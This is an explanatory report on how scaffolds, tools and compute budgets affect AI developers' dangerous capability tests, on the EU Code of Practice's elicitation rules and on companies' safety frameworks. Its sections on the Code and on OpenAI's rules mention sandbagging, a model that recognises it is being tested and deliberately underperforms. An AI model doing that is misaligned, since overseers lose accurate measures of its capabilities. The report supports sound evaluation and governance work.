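# Agent scaffolds, tools and compute budgets in AI developers' dangerous capability tests

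## What is elicitation, and why does the setup around a model matter?

Dangerous capability tests measure whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. The companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models run these tests before release and use the results to judge what safeguards a model needs. The tests also matter legally in the European Union, where companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. A provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the market. A downstream builder is anyone who makes a product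 or an agent on top of a provider's model.

A model's performance in a test depends heavily on the tools and time it is given. By itself, a language model turns text into text. If a user in a chat window asks it to find a password hidden in a program, it can only reason about what the user pastes in, and it may well fail. The same model may succeed if it has a command line to run the program, a way to keep notes, and hours to work instead of seconds.

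Harmless puzzle games show how large the effect can be. In ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a model has to explore unfamiliar two-dimensional games and work out their rules without instructions. The organization's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000.

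### What elicitation means

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full capability in a test. The glossary of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines it as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that testers can accurately measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive. Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, for instance through access to tools or computing power. A model's behaviour on a first try can fall well short of what someone could likely get out of it. Under-elicitation occurs when the setup is too weak to show what the model can do, so the score comes out too low.

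The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the UK government. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several candidate answers, using software to guide the model through repeated steps, and having multiple model instances criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI worries about tests that leave out these techniques because skilled or malicious users can apply them.

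How hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's best performance depends on what they want to measure, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments. Someone who wants to know how a customer-service assistant performs on an ordinary day should test it roughly as customers will use it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are instead concerned with the misuse actor, the person a risk scenario assumes will try to cause harm with the model. That person has every reason to look for a better setup.

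Written procedures for elicitation go back at least to March 2024, when METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published guidelines. METR told evaluators to do some basic elicitation first, then look at the remaining failures and treat those with an easy fix differently from the rest. At the time, METR presented this as informed guesswork.

### The parts of a setup

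To find out whether a model can carry out a long task, and not just describe one, testers run it as an agent, which is a system that works towards a goal over many steps with little human input. The software that lets the model do this is called a scaffold, or harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the scaffold determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when the run may stop.

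De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, argues that a harness has four essential parts. The first is a loop, without which the model answers once and stops. The second is tools, without which it cannot inspect or change anything outside its own text. The third is context management, because otherwise old output piles up and long tasks break down. The fourth is some form of control, such as a limit or an automatic check, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. The terms are not settled, and "harness" has an older meaning in testing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reserve "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that hosts the agent, records the run and handles grading, and use "scaffold" for the tools, prompts and feedback loops around the model.

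A tool is a function outside the model, such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor, that the scaffold runs when the model calls it. The token budget is the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model may read and write in one attempt. An attempt is one complete run at a task, from the first instruction to the final answer. Testers often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k matters a good deal, because a model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

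The budget is separate from the context window, which is the most text a model can handle in a single call. A run can exceed the window long before it uses up the budget. Context compaction replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary so that the model can continue.

Testers may also choose which version of the model to run. Released models refuse many requests that sound dangerous, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Testers can instead run a helpful-only model, which has had little or no training to refuse.

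### One attempt, step by step

Most agents run the same basic cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A capture-the-flag challenge can show what the cycle looks like in a test. This is a practice security puzzle in which the solver has to find a short hidden string, the flag. Suppose a folder holds a long log file and a locked archive with the flag inside. The archive's password is somewhere in the log, in a simple encoding.

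The scaffold begins by assembling a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools with the exact format for calling each one, a description of the working environment, and the user's request, which here is to find the flag and submit it. A test can go wrong even at this stage. If the prompt doesn't mention the command line, the model may explain how a person could open the archive instead of opening it, and the grader will find no flag. The model may also decline because getting into a locked archive resembles breaking into something. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model openly declines, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explanation. Outcome-only scoring counts both as failures.

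Next the model produces either a final answer or a tool call, in this case a command to list the files in the folder. The call has to fit the tool's format. Codex's shell tool, for example, takes the command as a list of separate strings rather than one line of text. A model used to a different format may get this wrong, and if the scaffold rejects the call without a useful error message, the model can spend the rest of the attempt trying to fix the syntax. Kirgis and colleagues write that tool-use errors account for half or more of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations.

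The scaffold then runs the command and appends the output to the prompt, so the next call to the model includes everything so far. The output lists two file names. The model searches the log for text that looks encoded and writes a short Python script to decode what it finds. If the test machine lacks a package the script needs, the script crashes, and a model with few steps left may never recover. Kirgis and colleagues recount a real case in which researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cyber security evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

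The prompt grows each time the loop repeats. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, and so exhaust the context window. In the puzzle, one command that prints the entire log might be enough. Scaffolds therefore track the prompt's length. The one in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents, checks after every tool result whether the accumulated text has passed a threshold, and compacts it if so. A scaffold without this step may crash when the window is full. If a scaffold compacts the text poorly and the summary omits the decoded password, the model searches the log for it again.

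The ARC-AGI-3 games show how much losing context can lower a model's score. *When the harness decides success* (2026) examines the gap between the two kinds of software by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in four configurations. With summaries and an instruction to take notes, the model averaged 63 points, against 72 with the full version, which also replays its earlier reasoning. Summaries and notes were therefore enough for most of what the better software achieved. However, the comparison covers only four games, which the researchers chose partly because the published gap on each was at least 20 points. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, a model reached 38.3% with the same two remedies, retained reasoning and compaction.

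The attempt ends when the model submits an answer or when the scaffold cuts it off at a limit on steps, time or cost. If the model has decoded the password and is about to open the archive when the token budget runs out, the grader records a failure, just as it would for a model that had never opened the log. Grading can also introduce errors, for instance if the grader accepts only an exact match and the model leaves a bracket off the right flag.

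### Why a score is a lower bound

In the table of results, all of these failures look like a genuine lack of skill. The reasoning that follows from this is simple enough to write down. Let p(m, s) be the share of tasks that model m solves with setup s. A test measures p for one setup, s₀. What matters for risk is the highest value of p over all the setups that the relevant people could build:

max p(m, s) ≥ p(m, s₀), where s ranges over those setups and s₀ is one of them.

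The model's true maximum may equal the measured score or be far above it, and we can't tell which from the test alone. Success on a task shows that at least one setup is good enough, but a model that fails with one setup might still succeed with another.

The inequality holds only if the successes are genuine and s₀ is a setup that the people in question could actually have. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to security challenges in online write-ups, which inflates the score. Luck can also raise a score on a small set of tasks. If a helpful-only model solves the puzzle, that is good evidence of the model's skill, but a member of the public who has only the released version, with its safeguards, may not be able to get the same result.

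How much a weak setup undermines a test depends on what the tester claims. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about token budgets. If testers claim to measure one particular combination of model, scaffold and budget, a tight limit is part of what they are measuring, and the only doubt is whether the result carries over to real use. If they claim to measure a general capacity for cyber attacks, a limit that stops the agent too soon undermines the measurement itself. A provider that says its model cannot do something dangerous is making a claim about general capacity.

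Timing makes this harder, because the provider tests before release, while downstream builders and misuse actors can keep improving their setups for as long as they have the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out on 24 July 2026, the best result of any model at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The testing window was so short that ARC Prize ran the games at only one level of reasoning effort. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how outside developers later put the same model into their own open-source harness and completed every level, scoring 99.95%. The two results may cover different sets of games, so the difference is not a clean measure of what the harness added. Still, someone who saw only the first score would have had little reason to expect the second. NVIDIA, whose own agent system completed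 all 183 levels of the public games, concludes that evaluating a model is different from evaluating an agent.

A provider cannot test a model with a scaffold that nobody has written yet, so it has to estimate which software, tools and compute budgets other people will use with the model. Samwald and colleagues wrote a version of this into the Code's recitals, under which the assessment should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which others may integrate the model and the computing resources available when it runs.

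## What does the EU Code of Practice require?

Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter, providers that sign the Code commit to testing their models with state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, their setup must match both what the relevant misuse actors could do with the model and the software and tools people are likely to use with it.

### Legal standing

The binding law is Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", according to the article's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of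 general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Article 55 doesn't mention scaffolds, token budgets or the tools a model can use during a test. Providers can rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

The Code is voluntary and creates no obligations of its own. The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Signatories benefit because the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that providers that have not signed carry out a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's, and warns that they may face more requests for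 information and for access to their models. The Code's wording on elicitation therefore matters even to a company that has refused to sign.

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Appendix 3.2. Meta is not on the list. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

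### "At least state-of-the-art" elicitation

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code of Practice, whose drafting Samwald and colleagues chaired, begins with a general requirement that signatories achieve "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that are also at least state of the art. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

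A provider therefore can't meet the duty just by showing that its rivals use the same scaffold. Suppose every provider ran its cyber tests with a plain agent loop and one attempt per task. That might count as best practice, but if researchers had published a clearly better method, that method would be the state of the art. The standard also changes over time, so the software behind the higher ARC-AGI-3 scores could be state of the art now but ordinary a year later.

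In many other places the Code requires only "appropriate" measures, and under the glossary best practice can count as appropriate. Appendix 3.2 does not include that option. The recitals mention an exception for when a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This exception is probably narrow in capability tests, because a low score from a weak setup does little to rule out the risk.

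Nobody has written down what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation at any given moment. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria and internal know-how. One of her examples is the decision about when to stop testing, which she says providers don't have to disclose as a decision. This is a problem for elicitation because there is always another prompt, tool or week of engineering to try. Measure 10.1 of the Code partly addresses this problem by having signatories keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can ask to see these records.

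The techniques must minimise both the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by recognising that it is being tested and deliberately doing worse (sandbagging). A measure that reduces one risk may not reduce the other. A larger token budget helps a model that runs out of tokens, but does not stop sandbagging.

The appendix then names some means:

- Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. Adapting it could mean a larger token budget or more attempts.
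- Rate limits cap how many requests an agent can send in a given period. A strict cap can stall a long run until its time is up.
- Scaffolding and tools can be adapted to suit the task.
- Fine-tuning is further training, for instance on worked examples of similar tasks or to remove refusals.
- Prompt engineering is the work of finding instructions that get better results.

On a literal reading, no single technique on this list is compulsory, because the Code introduces the list with "such as" rather than "including", which the glossary says marks the minimum required items. A provider could therefore skip fine-tuning if other methods brought out as much of the model's ability. But the aim is still to minimise under-elicitation, so a provider would struggle to defend skipping a technique that it had good reason to think would raise the score.

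The duty also depends on what counts as the model. Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, such as versions with access to different tools or with different safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" refers to all the versions that together make up the risk, including at least the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. A provider therefore can't treat a test of a chat version without tools as covering a version with access to a command line.

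### The first minimum: misuse actors

Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". A systemic risk scenario describes how a particular harm might come about, such as a criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks.

The wording concerns what these people could do. If the group in the scenario has the skill to write its own scaffold and the money for thousands of runs, the provider has to test with an equally good setup, even if it has no evidence that any such group has done this. How the provider releases the model also matters, because anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can fine-tune it, while someone who reaches the model only through the provider's servers may not be able to.

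However, the provider writes the scenarios. Measure 2.2 requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate", and Appendix 3.2 doesn't specify how strong an actor to assume. A scenario about a lone novice sets a much lower floor than one about a professional team.

### The second minimum: the expected use context

Signatories must also match the model's expected use context, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Any integration into an AI system that is "planned or considered" for the model informs that context, as does any integration currently used for similar models, if the signatory knows of it and cannot exclude a similar use of its own model. The glossary defines a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, based on the information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances, so a competitor's model can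 qualify.

Larkfield, an invented provider, is about to release a model called L4, which other companies' software can call over the internet. The table shows how the literal wording applies to seven setups.

| Setup | Does the second minimum cover it? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's own coding assistant, with a command line and context compaction, due at launch | Yes. Larkfield plans it. |
| A web-browsing agent that Larkfield's product team has discussed but not approved | Yes. Larkfield has considered it. |
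| An open-source hacking harness that people use with a rival's equally capable model, and that Larkfield's safety team has read about | Yes. Larkfield knows of it, and any customer could swap in L4. |
| A security firm's private harness for the same rival model, of which Larkfield has never heard | No. Larkfield doesn't know of it. |
| A laboratory robot system that runs on a rival's model and needs video input, which L4 cannot process | No. Larkfield can exclude a similar use. |
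| A harness that people use only with much weaker models from last year | No. Those models are not similar to L4. |
| A harness that a developer publishes a month after L4's release | No. Nobody is using it at the time of the test. |

The word "known" is the easiest to abuse. Taken alone, it covers only what Larkfield knows, not what it should have found out, so a provider could seem to lower its own minimum by not looking.

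A literal reading is only the first step in interpreting an EU text. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, on who in a company is responsible for risk, in three steps: the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the purpose. By the same steps, not knowing about a harness is a weak excuse for Larkfield. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather information about each risk, by methods such as web searches and market analyses, and Measure 3.2 requires them to use it in designing their tests. Under the recitals, what is reasonably foreseeable goes beyond what the provider happens to know, and the recitals call for the whole chapter to be interpreted in light of its purpose. A provider that overlooked a popular public harness would therefore struggle to defend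 its test, though it could more easily defend having missed the security firm's private one.

"Cannot exclude" puts the burden on the provider, because an integration counts unless there is a reason to rule it out. A technical obstacle, such as L4's inability to process video, is a good reason, but a ban in the terms of use is a weaker one. If Larkfield's terms forbid hacking tools, honest customers may comply, but the open-source harness will work just as well for someone who ignores the terms. The Code doesn't specify how certain the provider must be.

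It is also unclear whose plans count. If a large customer tells Larkfield that it intends to build a tool on L4 for testing companies' defences, the plain words "planned or considered for the model" cover the customer's plan. Larkfield could reply that those words refer only to its own products.

If L4 is far ahead of every other model, it has no similar models, so the similarity requirement, read literally, excludes harnesses built for weaker models, even though L4 could do more with them. But the text says "as informed by", so the listed integrations are probably better read as evidence about the expected use context than as a complete definition of it. On that reading, Larkfield should expect customers to move their existing harnesses to L4 as soon as it comes out. A provider that wanted a narrower test could still find some support in the wording.

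To match a setup, Larkfield may use its own harness instead of the open-source one if the two are equivalent. It would need evidence that they are, because a short description would leave out details of memory handling that can change a score as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

Both minimums begin with "at least", so a setup that satisfies them can still fall short of the general duty. Larkfield doesn't have to copy the security firm's private harness, which it has never heard of, but if state-of-the-art methods would produce a harness just as strong, the general duty requires a test of that strength. The first minimum requires the same if the misuse actors in Larkfield's scenarios could build such a harness.

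### What testers must receive

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give the people who do elicitation enough time to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days for all of this work as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and test methods. This is not a fixed minimum and may not always be enough, and the time must also suit the novelty of the method.

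The appendix requires compute budgets to be "adequate" but gives no figure. They must allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeated runs. Repeated runs show whether a success was luck and let testers report pass@k. Without parallel runs, a team with 20 days for testing may have to choose between long attempts and many attempts.

Testers must also have engineering support, including help with inspecting results and fixing software bugs or refusals that could make the model look less capable than it is. This requirement covers failures like the missing Python packages that lowered scores in Transluce's cyber evaluation.

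Testers must also have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". The appendix therefore doesn't oblige a provider to create a helpful-only model, but a provider without one would still have to deal with refusals in some other way.

Signatories must normally involve independent external evaluators in addition to their own teams, and must give them the same resources. A signatory that searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

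### What the AI Office gets to see

Before a signatory places a model on the market, it writes a Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.3, the report must include the test results and describe how the signatory conducted and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model, and how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. The signatory must also list the access and resources its testers received, and explain its assumptions about how people would use the model and build it into AI systems. Larkfield's explanation would show whether it had considered the hacking harness. Finally, the signatory must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is "fully elicited".

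The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be a whole trajectory, the record of everything the agent did in one attempt. The samples let the AI Office check for broken tools or refusals itself, but if a bug spoils one run in ten, five random samples have only about a 41% chance of including a spoiled run. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must supply any trajectory that materially shaped their view of a risk.

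These rules let the regulator see a provider's choices, but those choices can still differ between providers. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that differing methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. It also finds that evaluations have less consistently covered contexts such as trusted access programmes, in which a provider gives selected users special access. If those users get a version with fewer safeguards or more tools, the glossary's broad definition of "model" should bring that version into the assessment.

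Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose publication would weaken their safeguards. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which scaffold or token budget was used to obtain a score, even if the AI Office has the full description.

### When lighter tests are enough

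Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete, at a minimum, before placing a model on the market. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated and need not follow Appendix 3. Signatories choose what triggers these tests, for example a certain amount of training compute, a new stage of development or an increase in the compute available when the model runs. A quick check during training can therefore use a simple scaffold without breaching the Code, though its results may oblige the signatory to investigate further.

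The Code also makes concessions for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which is judged against an earlier model whose risks the provider has good reason to regard as acceptable. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. And the provider must know of no other difference, for instance in capabilities or affordances, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

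A provider with such a model is exempt from only some of the Code's requirements. It need not involve external evaluators in its tests, give outside researchers free access after release, publish a summary of its Model Report or send the routine six-monthly update. The Code doesn't list elicitation under Appendix 3.2 among the exemptions, although a signatory need not repeat parts of earlier assessments of the model that are still appropriate.

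The comparison depends on the setup. Two models might score equally well on a benchmark of short questions even if one is much better at staying on task during a long agent run. The Code requires signatories to run these benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to the standards in Appendix 3, so a provider shouldn't be able to qualify by testing the new model with a poor scaffold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

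The European Commission treated the first year, from 2 August 2025, as a period of good faith in which it would not fault signatories for implementing the code incompletely. It gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, as planned. The AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

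The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain uses in education and migration, have been delayed and now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, as Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay doesn't directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also sets out how the Commission would run its own tests. The Commission can demand the same level of access that a provider's employees have, including to a model's weights. It can specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests the provider must let through, and the provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The AI Office could therefore rerun a provider's test with a stronger scaffold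 and without tight rate limits. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those prove insufficient, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any provider under these rules or published guidance on what counts as state-of-the-art elicitation.

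The AI Office's recent work on testing has concentrated on who does the tests. In October it reported on a workshop about how to score the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November, announces another workshop for January 2027, on evaluators who would work inside a provider for an extended period with employee-like access. Among other questions, that workshop will consider whether such evaluators should see internal-only models and deployment logs and receive advance notice of new training methods.

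## What do developers promise, and what do their reports disclose?

Many large developers have published their own rules for testing dangerous capabilities, separately from the Code. Some are quite specific about the test setup. OpenAI, for example, has promised to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Developers have disclosed less about the setups they actually used. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation, looking at one model from each. It found descriptions from three and nothing from the other five.

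Companies usually call such a set of rules a frontier safety framework or policy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, drawing on a proposal by METR. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

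Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards. One example is being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. If the test setup is too weak to show that a model can cross a threshold, the company may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

### The promised setups

METR found language on full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The table summarises the relevant clauses as METR quoted them in December 2025, and adds xAI for comparison. G42 is a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Companies revise these documents often. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Google, Meta and xAI had last updated theirs between July and September 2025. Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between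 February and July 2026.

| Company | Scaffold, tools and training | Refusals | What the setup should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Best available scaffolds, highest system settings, and fine-tuning if it will release the weights | A version that almost never refuses | The high end of what misuse actors would try |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Basic fine-tuning at a minimum; possible gains from scaffolding, more fine-tuning and expert prompting | A version without safety training | A realistic attacker |
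| Microsoft | Fine-tuning, or prompts and scaffolds that enhance the capability | Not mentioned | The resources of the actors in its threat models |
| Meta | Tools and scaffolds in the current ecosystem | Not mentioned | What a particular threat actor might use |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" | Not mentioned | The systems people will probably build |
| G42 | Prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use | Techniques to overcome them | Not mentioned |
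| Amazon | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The "outer bounds" of the model's capabilities |
| xAI | No elicitation clause | No elicitation clause | No elicitation clause |

None of these clauses commits a company to a number of tokens or attempts.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most specific wording. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". A threat model is a company's account of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, at its highest settings and with the best scaffolds, so that refusals, low reasoning effort and agent errors don't hide the model's skill. It also adjusts its tests to the access people will have, for instance by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release.

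OpenAI could not test for some of its thresholds in a chat window, without giving the model tools. A model that reaches its High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches its Critical threshold needs safeguards during development too. One definition of Critical in cyber security is a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In biology, one definition is a model that can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat by itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.

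OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. However, its decision procedure gives low scores more weight than this suggests. OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, with "indicative thresholds" set in advance. If no score crosses its threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, may conclude from these scores alone that the model is below High and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a closer look, for example by outside experts or through laboratory studies, but doesn't have to. Whether it is safe to rely on low scores in this way depends on how far below the real danger level OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds, and the framework gives no figure for this margin.

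Under OpenAI's rule for sandbagging, testers should either find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI doesn't always wait for a test to prove that a model is dangerous. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and the views of experts. OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Eleven days after the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The elicitation standard from April 2025 may change as well.

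Microsoft makes the strongest promise about tools. Its testers may connect the model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance", or have several agents work together. But Microsoft presents fine-tuning and scaffolding as alternatives, so a test with a good scaffold and no fine-tuning would keep the promise. Microsoft also says that the resources used in elicitation should be "extrapolated out" to those of the actors in its threat models. Testers therefore have to estimate what the model could do with as much money and effort as a criminal organisation would use, but they don't have to spend that much themselves.

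When Meta prepares the test version of a model, it considers which tools and scaffolds a particular threat actor might use. It may also consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get enough computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. This makes the scenario more realistic, but it also lets Meta argue that a powerful setup is beyond the attacker's means. Meta has made no commitment under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, so its own wording matters more than a signatory's would.

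In its clause, Google seeks to make it "more likely" that its tests also cover the systems downstream builders will probably produce with the model. This resembles the Code's minimum for the expected use context. The clause doesn't mention attackers, but as a signatory of the Code, Google has to match them in its tests anyway.

Amazon sets an ambitious goal, since the outer bounds of a model's capabilities would include what it can do with the best possible setup, but the clause names no technique for finding them. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, and METR quotes its framework as covering thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". xAI made a stronger commitment on elicitation by signing the Code's safety and security chapter.

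Suppose Larkfield, the invented provider, has to test L4's ability to carry out cyber attacks and knows of a popular open-source hacking harness. OpenAI's wording would require it to use that harness or something at least as good, with a version of L4 that almost never refuses. Meta's would cover the harness if the attacker in Larkfield's scenario might plausibly use it. Under Google's, Larkfield would first ask whether people are likely to build such systems with L4, and the harness's popularity suggests they are. If only one criminal group had the harness, Google's wording would hardly cover it, but OpenAI's still could if the group fitted the threat model and Larkfield knew what the harness could do. Under Amazon's wording, Larkfield would have to work out the method for itself.

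Some companies use a simple test to decide whether they need to run thorough ones. Magic, a developer of coding models, promises a full set of dangerous capability tests once its models exceed 50% on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench. G42 presumes a model is below a threshold if it does worse on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have already judged clearly below that threshold. This saves effort on weak models, but if the simple test is set up poorly, a company could wrongly skip the thorough ones.

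Companies also differ on when they would retest models as setups improve. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the clearest rule, which required a full assessment once six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model hadn't changed. Microsoft repeats its initial screening at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". It also reapplies its framework if a change, such as opening up fine-tuning or adding major features, makes an earlier report out of date. Google looks for new capabilities or better performance in later versions of a model, and Amazon retests before major updates. Neither wording clearly requires a new test when somebody publishes a better scaffold.

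### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic's first policy called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next threshold, according to the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had kept to the policy. It found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The public knows about these gaps only because Anthropic chose to disclose them, on the policy's web page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought it unlikely that they had led to substantial under-elicitation, and it began to track such gaps systematically. It also extended its testing interval from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

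In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the two numbers with a general requirement to match the efforts that potential adversaries would make. The company said that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to say how large the buffer should be.

By May 2025, this requirement had become a detailed standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). To treat a model as safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to show that researchers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model on the relevant tasks. The researchers needed enough resources to extrapolate to what realistic attackers could do. Because attackers might steal the model's weights or get around its refusals, the researchers had to test versions without safety training. They had to at least fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools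 and refuse less often. They also had to check that low scores reflected the model's abilities rather than a fault in the test, and informally forecast how much better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing.

The standard had limits. Anthropic's assessment excluded only surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, which it defined as those available to a moderately resourced group without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A state agency with its own engineers could do more than such a group. Still, version 2.2 put the burden of proof on Anthropic. If the company could not show that the model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

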